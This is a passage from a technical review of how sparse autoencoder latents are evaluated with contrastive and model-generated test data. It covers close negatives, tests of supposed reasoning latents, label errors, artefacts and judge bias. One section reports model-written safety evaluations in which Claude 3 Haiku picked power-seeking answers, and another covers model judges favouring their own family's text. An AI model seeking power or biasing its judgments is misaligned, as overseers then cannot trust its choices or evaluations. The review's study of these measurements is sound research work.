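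The 0.63 is useful for comparing descriptions on the same sentences, but it doesn't estimate precision on ordinary text. If all ten close negatives had been about orchids, it would have been 0.50. If the latent fires on 60% of the flower sentences in ordinary text, the true precision of "flowers" is 0.60, and the test came close only by luck. Random negatives make precision look too high. Activating sentences make up half of the test but well under 1% of ordinary text, so the judge has far too few chances to wrongly accept a non-activating sentence.

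Close negatives such as "She rose from the table" can also test the latent itself, rather than its description. For each concept in AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, a language model writes texts that express the concept, texts about other things, and close negatives that use related words in a different sense. The benchmark measures how well a latent's activation separates the positive texts from the negative ones.

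Sparse autoencoders did badly on this test compared with a simple alternative, the difference between a model's average activations on texts with and without the concept. The comparison favours the alternative, partly because it learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect. The concepts also come from automatic descriptions of the latents, so a latent with a bad description has to detect a concept it may not represent.

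Both uses of close negatives are attempts to prove an interpretation wrong, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applies the same approach to supposed reasoning latents, using inserted tokens and counterexamples. In a human version by He et al., three annotators saw a description and two similar texts and had to pick the one that activated the latent. This resembles the Contrastive Eval, except that the annotators get a description instead of examples and both texts fit the same general topic, so a description as broad as "flowers" wouldn't help them choose between a sentence about tulips and one about lilies.

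## Do latents picked out by contrastive data respond to the concept or to surface cues?

Researchers also use contrastive text to find latents for a concept in the first place. They run a model on texts with and without the concept and keep the latents whose activations differ most. This is a common way to look for latents that represent reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested latents chosen this way and found none that reliably tracked reasoning. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the same paper as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma and Sojoudi also worked on the 2025 study of close negatives for descriptions.)

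### Choosing latents by effect size

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers compare these reasoning traces with other text. For example, *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) compares the latents active when a model reasons at length with those active when it doesn't. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues instead looked for latents that respond to vocabulary typical of reasoning. Amplifying these latents raised benchmark scores by 2.2% and made the traces 20.5% longer.

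Ma and colleagues took 1,000 reasoning traces and 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The traces came from either a set of hard maths problems or a set of questions on many topics. For each latent, they recorded the highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread. With equal numbers of texts on each side,

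$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_R^2 + s_N^2}{2}}$$

where *R* stands for reasoning, *N* for non-reasoning, and $s_R$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations. Suppose a latent averages 6 on the traces, with a standard deviation of 5, and 2 on the Pile passages, with a standard deviation of 3. Then *s* is √17, or about 4.1, and *d* is 4/4.1, or about 0.97. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

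The 100 latents with the highest *d* became the candidates. Their average *d* was between about 0.6 and 1.0, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Even a "large" effect leaves a lot of overlap between activations on the two kinds of text. In one set of 100 candidates with an average *d* of 0.83, a random reasoning trace had a higher activation than a random Pile passage only about 67% of the time.

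Which latents became candidates also depended heavily on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates from the maths traces were also among the 100 from the general traces. A latent that responds to reasoning in general should be on both lists, so most of the candidates probably respond to something else.

This is unsurprising because the two sets of text differ in much more than reasoning. Language models wrote the traces, often in the first person, while the Pile contains books, academic papers and web pages. Ma and colleagues also cut every text to 64 tokens. If they kept the beginning of each trace, many of the "reasoning" texts are mostly preamble, such as "First, I need to consider".

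### Token injection

If a latent represents reasoning, inserting a few words into unrelated text shouldn't activate it. For each candidate latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning traces. They inserted some of these tokens into Pile passages, usually three per 64-token passage. They tried eight insertion methods, including putting the tokens at the start, spreading them out, replacing random words and inserting short phrases.

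They compared 500 passages with inserted tokens to 500 without, again using Cohen's *d*, and classified each latent by the method that had the largest effect. The table gives the results for maths traces in four models:

| Effect of the tokens | Class | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 59% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 18% | 18% | 9% | 18% |
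| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 18% | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Below 0.2 | Context-dependent | 5% | 17% | 54% | 44% |

(For the Gemma-3-4B column, they ranked candidates by how well activation separates the two kinds of text. Ranking by Cohen's *d* gave similar results.)

Ma and colleagues report that tokens activated 45% to 90% of the candidates across 22 configurations, but a few configurations in their appendices fall outside that range, and the full range is 43% to 96%. These figures include small effects. In Gemma-2-2B, more than half of the candidates responded to the tokens, but only 20% showed a medium or large effect.

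The average effects also differ between model families. At one layer of Gemma-3-4B, the inserted tokens had an average effect of 1.41, larger than the original difference between reasoning and non-reasoning text. In Gemma-2-2B, the average effect was 0.28, less than half of the original difference of 0.64. Individual tokens therefore seem to explain most of the contrast in some models but less of it in others.

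Ma and colleagues also compared raw activations in Gemma-3-12B. The average over all candidate latents was 417 on Pile passages, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning traces, which they describe as parity. But a few latents with very large activations can dominate an average. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so injecting tokens raised the median by only about a third of the difference between Pile passages and reasoning traces.

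None of the eight methods inserts random words, which would have been a useful control. In one configuration, putting tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of latents, but some of the increase it produced could come from disrupting the opening of the passage.

A token-driven latent might also respond to reasoning. For example, it could fire both on the word "therefore" and on deductions that don't use the word. Token injection would reveal only its response to the word. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such latents.

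### Counterexamples written by a model

Ma and colleagues put the context-dependent latents through a harder test. They sampled up to 20 per configuration and had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each one detects. In each round, the model wrote five texts that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the latent, and five paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning traces that were meant to keep the reasoning without activating the latent.

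The search ended after ten rounds, or earlier if it found three successful texts of each kind. A text without reasoning succeeded if the latent's activation on it was more than half of the latent's maximum on the reasoning traces, and a paraphrase succeeded if the activation was below 5% of that maximum. These thresholds are demanding, so a successful text is fairly strong evidence that the latent doesn't track reasoning.

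One latent detected the phrase "First, I need to". It fired equally strongly on a trace that solves a sum and on a passage that begins "First, I need to wipe the table", but it did not fire on a reworded solution to a sum about stamps.

Ma and colleagues tested 153 latents this way in their main experiments and 117 more in three other models, and none met their criteria for a reasoning latent. This result isn't decisive, because the search would also rule out some fairly good latents. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds against a latent. The generator has up to 50 attempts of each kind and needs three successes of each. If the attempts are independent, it will reach three of each kind about 79% of the time.

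The speed of the search is better evidence. In the main experiments, 75% of latents failed within two rounds. A latent that withstands nine attempts in ten would fail that quickly only about 0.5% of the time, so most of the latents must have withstood a much smaller share of attempts, even if the generator improved somewhat between rounds.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One text labeled non-reasoning is about a prisoner who has to hide from the guards, reach a ventilation shaft and open its grate with a knife. That is a plan, and planning is usually considered a form of reasoning. Another is about working out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf. Conversely, some paraphrases of reasoning traces keep the conclusion but drop the steps that led to it, so a latent for reasoning should not activate on them.

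Other texts pack many of a latent's associated words into a few unnatural sentences. These texts show that the words can activate the latent, but not that they often do so in ordinary text. Plenty of examples, such as the one about wiping the table, don't have these problems. Still, it would have been better if people had labeled the texts without knowing the latent's activation.

### The steering study

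Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the top candidates in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time, while the model answered questions. They used AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Latent amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

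The paper describes these changes as minimal, but two of the GPQA scores fell by 18 and 24 points. Both scores ended up below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention probably made the model's output incoherent or stopped it from giving valid answers.

A drop or gain in score does not show what a latent represents. Amplifying a latent for the word "wait" makes a model write "wait" more often, which may lead it to check its work. Ma and colleagues point out that simple changes to the length and wording of a model's output can improve benchmark scores considerably. The longer traces and higher scores that Galichin and colleagues report could therefore come from latents for reasoning or from latents for words that prompt more reasoning.

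### Why sparsity might favour cues

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why a sparse autoencoder might represent a cue better than the behaviour that accompanies it. They model the activation vector of a reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", and is the same in every trace. The random vector *g* represents everything else about the reasoning, which varies from trace to trace. It is spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1. All *k* directions are orthogonal, and the autoencoder has a latent for each.

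The latent activations *z* are chosen to minimise

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the columns of *W* are the *k* directions. This is the same trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity as in the standard autoencoder loss, except that the directions are fixed. (The latents here can also take negative values.) Because the directions are at right angles, each latent can be solved for separately. The penalty moves every value towards zero by λ/2, and anything smaller than λ/2 becomes zero.

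The cue keeps an activation of *a* − λ/2, as long as *a* is larger than λ/2. The rest of the reasoning has a typical value of only *b*/√(*k* − 1) in each direction. With enough directions, almost all of these values fall below the cutoff. Ma and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

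so the expected amount that survives shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

For example, let *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.4, which puts the cutoff at 0.2. The cue latent then has an activation of 0.8. If the rest of the reasoning is spread over four directions, its typical value in each is 0.5, and the latents retain about 50% of its squared length. If it is spread over 100 directions, its typical value in each is 0.1, and the latents retain about 1%. In both cases, the cue and the rest contribute equally to the original activations. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only the *K* largest activations.

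The theorem assumes a very idealised setting. Real autoencoders have to learn their directions, which overlap, and the theorem doesn't cover training. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

The most important assumption is that reasoning traces share no direction except the cue. If they also shared a direction for drawing a conclusion, the penalty would preserve it just as it preserves the cue. The theorem therefore explains how the penalty could favor a cue over reasoning if reasoning has no common direction, but it doesn't establish whether that is true of real models.

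### Single latents and whole activation vectors

There is some evidence that models represent types of reasoning consistently. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) labelled parts of maths and science traces with eight operations, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction and doing arithmetic. They then looked for directions in the model's full activation vectors that separate each operation from the others.

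In Qwen3-8B, parts of a trace that contained a given operation scored higher on that operation's direction than parts that didn't 94% of the time. The better of two classifiers that only counted words reached 85%. The directions still reached 92% on passages with vocabulary typical of a different operation.

These directions distinguish types of reasoning from each other, not reasoning from other text. Word counts also ignore word order, so part of the advantage may come from phrasing. But the results suggest information about reasoning can be present in a model's activations even if no single latent isolates it. Ma and colleagues tested latents one at a time and say reasoning may be spread over many latents.

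### What would count in a latent's favour?

Ma and colleagues require a reasoning latent to fire reliably on reasoning, to stay inactive on text that merely contains typical reasoning words, and to respond similarly when the reasoning is reworded. These are reasonable goals, but the search for counterexamples has no clear passing score. Three latents in the main experiments lasted all ten rounds but still did not count as reasoning latents.

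It would help to run the same search on a latent that should pass, such as the one for Arabic script. English text shouldn't activate that latent strongly, but any paraphrase in Arabic should. If the search "falsified" it too, the test would be too strict for us to learn much about reasoning from it.

A fairer test would measure how often a latent succeeds on texts that weren't written to make that particular latent fail. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. The researchers chose one latent per autoencoder for each of five types of reasoning and fixed a detection threshold that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceed. After that, they had a language model rewrite 100 new passages of each type in two ways, one that kept the reasoning but removed its usual cue words and one that kept cue words but removed the reasoning.

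For backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice, latents from two ordinary autoencoders detected fewer than 5% of the passages without cues, about as poor a result as the findings of Ma and colleagues would suggest. A latent from an autoencoder trained on the average activation of a whole passage detected 66%, which shows that a latent can do well on such a test.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The passages with cues but no reasoning used words associated with the ordinary autoencoders' latents, so the passage-level latent was never tested against its own cues. Wang and colleagues also average the share of reasoning passages detected with the share of cue-only passages rejected, so a latent that never fires would score 50%. One ordinary autoencoder scored 46.6% across the five types, and several versions of a passage-level design scored moderately higher, between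 59% and 64%.

### Matching the cues

A dataset can avoid much of this trouble by including the same cues on both sides. For backtracking and the word "wait", that takes four kinds of text:

| | With "wait" | Without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | "Wait, the bridge is closed. I'll use the tunnel." | "The bridge is closed, so I'll use the tunnel instead." |
| No backtracking | "Wait near the bridge and I'll collect you." | "The bridge is older than the tunnel." |

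Comparing reasoning traces with ordinary text mostly means comparing text that has both backtracking and the word "wait" (top left) with text that has neither (bottom right). Suppose one latent has an activation of 5 whenever the text contains "wait", and another has an activation of 5 whenever the text backtracks. Both show a difference of 5 in that comparison. If the researcher instead subtracts the average of the bottom row (no backtracking) from the average of the top row (backtracking), the difference is 0 for the "wait" latent and still 5 for the backtracking latent.

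Controlling for surface cues works only for cues that the researcher has thought of. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, looked for latents that separate good reasoning from bad, using traces that had received high or low rewards in training. The latents they selected separated the two groups, but 99% of the high-reward traces contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and the high-reward traces were much longer. On new traces, a simple classifier based on words and short phrases ranked a high-reward trace above a low-reward one 75% of the time. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly reflect whether the answer is complete.

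Researchers can check whether a classifier that uses only word counts separates the two sides of the dataset before they look at any latents. If it does, latents for individual words can too, and the classifier's most useful words show which cues to match. The classifier should be simple because reasoning has to appear in the text somehow, so a strong language model could tell even well-matched sides apart.

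The same check would be useful for CE-Bench. A word-count classifier trained on half the subjects and tested on the other half would show whether differences like the extra negation in the Null Device story recur across the dataset.

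## What can go wrong when a language model writes the test data?

A language model that generates a contrastive dataset can write a text that belongs on the other side of the pair, include cues other than the tested concept that distinguish the two sides, or repeat itself. Its style may suit some latents better than others, and its texts may differ from anything people write. If models from the same family also describe or judge the latents, they may make the same mistakes.

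Most of the evidence about these faults comes from ordinary benchmarks, which score a model's answers, and from probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. Researchers have rarely measured how much the faults change the scores of latents, so claims about that effect are mostly inference.

### Model-written evaluations

Language models were already writing tests of other models' behaviour in 2022, when Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. One of their datasets has 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, one of which tests whether a model's answers express a desire for power. People wrote about a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked.

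*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 post, compares human-written and model-written questions. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. The post also reports questions that appear more than ten times, answer options with hints such as "PICK THIS", and reversed answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking. A reversed key could explain most of the power-seeking gap, which was the largest. If it affected only the model-written questions and nobody corrected it before the comparison, Haiku actually gave the power-seeking answer to 12% of those questions.

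A simple classifier could tell human-written from model-written power-seeking questions with 99% accuracy, but the researchers who ran it had trouble telling them apart when they read random examples. Spot checks can catch a broken question but easily miss a subtle pattern across thousands of questions.

Regenerating the questions with a newer model cut the gap to two or three points, but only when the prompt included topics taken from the human-written questions. So part of the original gap probably came from the choice of topics.

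### Wrong labels

The simplest fault is a text that doesn't match its label. A model asked to remove the politeness from "Could you possibly pass the salt?" might write "Would you pass the salt?", which is still polite. When asked for a positive example, it might name the concept without including it. "Tom made a sarcastic remark about the weather" mentions sarcasm but isn't sarcastic.

Suppose a latent fires on a share *s* of texts that contain the concept and a share *f* of texts that don't. If a share *p* of the positives lack the concept and a share *q* of the negatives contain it, the measured difference in firing rates is

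$$\bigl[(1-p)s + pf\bigr] - \bigl[qs + (1-q)f\bigr] = (1-p-q)(s-f)$$

With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, the true difference *s* − *f* is 0.9. If 10% of the positives and 20% of the negatives are mislabeled, the measured difference falls to 0.63, which makes a good latent look mediocre.

The generator's errors can be related to the latent being tested. If it is asked for sarcastic texts but writes texts that only mention sarcasm, they would raise the score of a latent for the word "sarcastic" and lower the score of a latent for sarcasm itself. The Contrastive Eval avoids most of this problem because the latent's activation determines the correct answer, but AxBench and CE-Bench rely on the generator to write texts that match their labels.

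Wrong labels can also bias ordinary benchmarks. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests and found that models tend to do unusually well on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers attribute 67% of this advantage in maths, and 80% in language understanding, to wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake in the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test. Similarly, if a model from the generator's family checks the labels of contrastive pairs, it may accept the generator's bad negatives.

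A better check is to label each text without knowing which side it was meant for. Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues did this in *CG-Probes* (2026), where they built probes to detect urgent queries from Czech cancer patients. One model rewrote real queries to make them more urgent, and a model from another company graded the results without seeing the intended grade. Its grades confirmed 94% of the rewrites for medical urgency and 90% for psychological urgency, and the team discarded the rest.

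Discarding every disputed text can leave a dataset of obvious examples, because a checker is most likely to get the subtle cases wrong. It helps to have people read a sample that includes some of the rejected texts. If they find no mistakes in 60 randomly chosen texts from the final dataset, the true error rate is probably below 5%.

### Artefacts

Even correctly labelled texts can contain artefacts, cues that reveal which side of the contrast a text is on without expressing the concept. To test for these, Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, recreated part of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then gave a classifier only the second sentence of each pair. That sentence alone shouldn't reveal the answer, so the classifier should be right about a third of the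 time.

Such a classifier was right 72% of the time on the original dataset, which crowd workers wrote, and 86% to 96% of the time on versions written by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. The models reused stock phrases. Roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming, because someone who is hiking or cooking can't also be swimming, and it wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Two of the words that revealed the answers in Llama 2's version came from an example in its prompt, just as prompt wording ended up in CE-Bench's story about the Apex Computer.

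These problems occurred even though the labels were mostly correct. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the labels in a sample of GPT-4's data, slightly more than the 92.7% for the original data.

For contrastive pairs, the equivalent is the word-count check from the previous section, with the classifier seeing one text at a time. Both texts in a pair have to be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the classifier might learn from an angry story about soup that "soup" indicates anger and then misclassify the calm version, which would make its accuracy misleadingly low.

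The classifier can also work from surface features instead of words, which makes the cues easier to identify. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used six:

- the number of negations
- whether the text starts with a negation
- the share of hedging words
- the number of words
- average word length
- the variety of words

The classifier was tested on 14 ordinary benchmarks and scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (chance is 0.5). On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the AUC was 0.715, mostly because of negation. On HaluEval QA it was 0.973, because the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. On MedHallu, which has false medical answers written by a model, it was 0.821, and length explained only part of that result.

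A high AUC isn't always a fault, because the classifier may be using cues that belong to the concept. Namjoo and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer to a question about a misconception. Similarly, if the concept is refusal, we would expect more negation in the positive examples. A researcher has to decide which cues belong to the concept, preferably before running the classifier.

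To remove the other cues, Namjoo and colleagues delete the pairs that contribute most to them. Each pair *i* gets the score

$$b_i = \sum_f |\beta_f|\,|d_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,d_{i,f}\,\bar{d}_f > 0\,\right]$$

Here $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight on feature *f*, $d_{i,f}$ is the difference between the pair's two texts on that feature, and $\bar{d}_f$ is the average difference across the dataset. A feature counts only if the pair differs on it in the same direction as the dataset average. For example, suppose positives are usually longer and have more negations, with weights of 0.5 for length and 1.2 for negation. A pair with differences of 2 in length and −1 in negation scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, and a pair with differences of 1 in both scores 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, so the procedure removes the second pair first. It then refits the classifier and repeats until the AUC is low enough. Finally,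 it restores any pairs it can without exceeding the limit.

For TruthfulQA, pruning lowered the AUC to 0.528 but removed 314 of the 790 pairs. CE-Bench has only five pairs per subject, so losing a similar share could eliminate some subjects. Pruning also fixes only the features on the list. With generated data, it may be more practical to rewrite the worst pairs and check their labels again.

### Low diversity

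A dataset with 5,000 pairs can contain much less information than that number suggests. If the pairs come in groups of *m* and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, then the average over *n* pairs is about as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent pairs. CE-Bench has *n* = 5,000 and *m* = 5. If the five pairs for a subject have a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), they are worth about 1,470 independent pairs. Repetition across subjects does more damage. If stories about a powerful thing and a useless thing recur so often that all 5,000 pairs have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, they are worth about ten.

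Some concepts need more diverse test data than others. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on generated conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. The data for each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. A probe trained on one generated kind and tested on the others had an average AUC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, but 0.80 for instruction following. About 7 to 11 examples of a typical kind were enough to give the probe half of its eventual improvement. For instruction following, a mixed dataset had to be about five times as large to give the same improvement, because the other kinds hardly helped.

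These results concern training data for probes, but the same reasoning should apply to test data for latents. For example, a reply can fail to follow instructions by refusing, contradicting a document or embellishing a story. A hundred refusals would give a precise estimate of how a latent responds to refusals, but little information about how it responds to the other failures. Researchers should therefore give the generator a list of the kinds of failure to cover and report a score for each.

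The generator can still produce near-copies within a kind. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) reduce this in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* by generating about four times as many texts as they need and keeping those least like the others. In their translation tests, this lowered the advantage models had on texts they had generated themselves. When calculating a margin of error, researchers should also resample whole subjects or scenes instead of single pairs, so that near-copies don't make the score look more certain than it is.

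### The generator's style

A style shared by both sides of a pair can affect scores even if it doesn't reveal the labels. GPT-4.1 wrote all of CE-Bench's stories, and an autoencoder with many latents for dramatic fiction might respond more strongly to them than one trained mainly on technical text. Gulko and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and the benchmark's focus on narrative text, but they don't estimate how much either affects scores.

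Generated stories have stereotyped content too. For *CroCoSyn*, Escouflaire (2026) had small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral write 25,920 film synopses. In the action films, detectives and mercenaries were more often men, while hackers and journalists were more often women. A pair meant to contrast a detective with a journalist could therefore also contrast a man with a woman. Escouflaire's prompts use every combination of settings such as genre, period and the protagonist's gender equally often. The same design would prevent one gender from being more common on one side of a contrastive dataset.

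Yuan and colleagues found that style was the smallest source of the advantage models have on tests they wrote themselves, accounting for 15% of it in maths and 9% in language understanding. This is only mildly reassuring for evaluating latents, because many latents respond to the phrasing itself, whereas a model can answer a question correctly however it is phrased.

Using several generators should help. In Yuan and colleagues' method, generators paraphrase each other's questions and correct each other's answer keys, among other steps. The full method raised the correlation between model-written and human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. But different models share some habits. Proebsting and Poliak's classifiers did much better on text from a model they had not been trained on than on text by people. If an autoencoder gets the same score on data from two generators, the generators'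 shared style could still be the reason, so it is worth including some pairs written by people.

### From generated text to natural text

The generated examples can also cover too narrow a version of the concept. Checkervarty first gave four generators only a definition of instruction following and one contrasting example. Probes trained on 590 of the resulting conversations had an average AUC of 0.71 on separate evaluation data. The same type of probe reached 0.98 when trained on the evaluation data itself, so the activations contained the necessary information and the problem was in the generated examples.

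Generated text also made concepts look more uniform than they were in real samples. This is how well probes trained on one kind of conversation did on the other kinds:

| Concept | AUC, generated text | AUC, real samples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction following | 0.80 | 0.59 |

One explanation is that the generators used similar cues in every kind of conversation. They may also have written clearer examples. Either way, a latent that responds to all the generated forms of a concept may miss some of the natural ones.

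Switching from generated to real text can change one method's score more than another's. Řeháček and colleagues compared their probes with language models that graded the same queries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with oncologists, the language models scored 0.94 to 0.99 on generated queries but only 0.64 to 0.89 on real ones. The probe for medical urgency scored 0.63 on generated queries and 0.65 on real ones. Testing only on generated queries would have greatly overstated the language models' advantage over the probe.

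Part of the difference probably comes from how the team chose the queries. The generated queries mostly filled gaps in the most urgent grades, which may be easier to recognise. A language model had also screened them, which removed the queries most likely to confuse such a model.

One remedy is to test on natural text as well, as FADE does. Even a hundred natural examples can reveal a large drop in how often a latent fires. If it fires on 90% of generated examples and 50% of a hundred natural ones, the margin of error on the 50% is about ten points, far too small to explain the 40-point gap.

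### One model family in several roles

The same model often does more than one job in these tests. In Ma and colleagues' search for counterexamples, for instance, Gemini 3 Pro both described the latents and wrote the texts. If the model that writes the descriptions and the model that writes the texts come from the same family, they may interpret a vague phrase the same way, so a description that would mislead a person can still pass.

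Another risk is that a model used as a judge may favor text from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families compared answers to ordinary prompts. Answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the other judges. The judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, with each token about twice as probable on average. Adjusting for this shrank the estimated effect of family by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity was the cause.

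Other studies find that simple measures exaggerate self-preference bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better, and that harmful bias persists mainly on questions the judge itself answers badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats four well-known experiments and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

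The risk is probably even smaller for the Contrastive Eval. The generator writes both sentences, so a judge's bias toward the generator's style shouldn't favor either one. Using a generator and judge from the same model family matters more when the correct answer comes from a model's judgment instead of a measured activation, for example when a model decides whether a text contains the concept.

Xu and colleagues found that the bias from writing a test adds to the bias from judging it. In translation from four languages with little training data, models ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher (out of three) when they had written the test texts, and 0.26 to 0.55 places higher when they also did the judging. Xu and colleagues describe the bias as near zero for open-ended chat in English. This fits Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other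 models ranked it, about the same as in the African language Bemba.

The best check is to swap the roles. Suppose two model families, A and B, each write half of the texts and each judge all of them. The invented numbers are the judges' accuracy at predicting activations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts by A | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Texts by B | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Judge A does 0.10 better on A's texts than on B's, but judge B also does slightly better on A's texts, so part of the gap exists because those texts are easier. Comparing the judges on the same texts is fairer. The judge from the writer's family is ahead by 0.06 on A's texts and by 0.02 on B's. Averaging these leads cancels out any overall difference in skill between the judges and gives 0.04 as the effect of sharing a family. Awuni and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because the simpler one mostly measured the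 quality of each family's answers.

Reversing the order of two answers also changed which one the judges preferred 55% of the time. The judges were fairly old open models, and newer ones may be more consistent, but any test with two options should still present them in both orders.

### Why use generated text at all?

Some concepts are too rare in real data to study without synthetic examples. Řeháček and colleagues started with almost 80,000 real search queries, from which a language model picked and graded about 10,000. Only two of these expressed suicidal intent. The team got hundreds of examples by rewriting ordinary queries. An oncologist reviewed the generated queries for the evaluation and accepted nearly all of them as plausible.

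Generating queries also allows closer matching. For the two urgency scales, Řeháček and colleagues could pair many rewritten queries with originals on the same topic. For a third scale, topic sensitivity, they used only real queries and had no such pairs. Topic explained 81% of the variation in the sensitivity probe's scores, compared with 12% and 22% for the urgency probes. Topic sensitivity necessarily depends partly on topic, but they conclude that this probe had mostly learned to separate clinical from administrative text.

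Test data written by people has artefacts too. Crowd workers left many in SNLI, and the people who wrote TruthfulQA left enough that six surface features predict the right answer 69% of the time. Some generated text has also passed human checks, including the text in Tian and colleagues' study of sensitivity. A generator's faults are at least easy to fix, because a researcher can change the prompt and produce a new dataset within hours.

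### Checking a dataset in order

Suppose the concept is gratitude, and the generator writes this pair:

- "Nadia was deeply grateful, and her heart swelled as she thanked the driver for waiting."
- "Nadia said nothing to the driver, but she smiled as she sat down."

The first five checks below should come before anyone looks at activations, so that the researcher isn't tempted to keep the pairs that make a favourite latent look good. The label check comes early to avoid editing texts that are on the wrong side of the contrast.

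1. **Write down the intended difference.** Only the first sentence should express gratitude. The people, the event and the length should stay the same.
2. **Label the texts blind.** Three people read the sentences separately, mixed with others. Two of them think Nadia's smile is grateful, so the pair fails. The researcher changes the second sentence to "Nadia said nothing to the driver and sat down."
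3. **Look for artefacts.** The sentences now have 15 and 9 words, and only the second has a negation. A simple classifier finds the same pattern in many other pairs. The researcher asks for shorter, plainer sentences and gets "Nadia thanked the driver for waiting" and "Nadia paid the driver for waiting". These go back to the readers, because a rewrite can introduce a new labelling error.
4. **Separate the concept from its usual words.** A latent for the word "thanked" would still pass. The researcher adds "Thanks to the rain, Nadia missed the bus", which has a similar word but no gratitude, and "'You waited for me! You're so kind,' Nadia told the driver", which has gratitude without the word.
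5. **Count the scenes.** If 30 of the 50 pairs involve thanking a driver, the dataset needs other situations, such as a gift, a hospital visit or help with an exam.
6. **Change the writer.** A model from another company writes a second set for the same scenes, and a person writes a few pairs. If a latent does well only on the first set, it may be responding to the original generator's style.
7. **Try natural text.** The researcher collects thank-you letters and other letters of similar length, and reports the latent's results on them separately.
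8. **Change the judge.** If the test uses one, a model from a different family repeats the judging, with the two sentences in both orders.

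## Do the scores distinguish latents from neurons and from random directions?

Even with good test texts, an interpretability score means little on its own. A researcher who gets 0.88 for an autoencoder also needs to know what the same test gives for units that ought to do worse:

| Comparison case | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The language model's own neurons | Training an autoencoder added little |
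| An autoencoder with some parts fixed at random values | The score doesn't depend on what those parts normally learn |
| An autoencoder for an untrained language model | The score doesn't depend on what language models learn |

### Early comparisons with neurons

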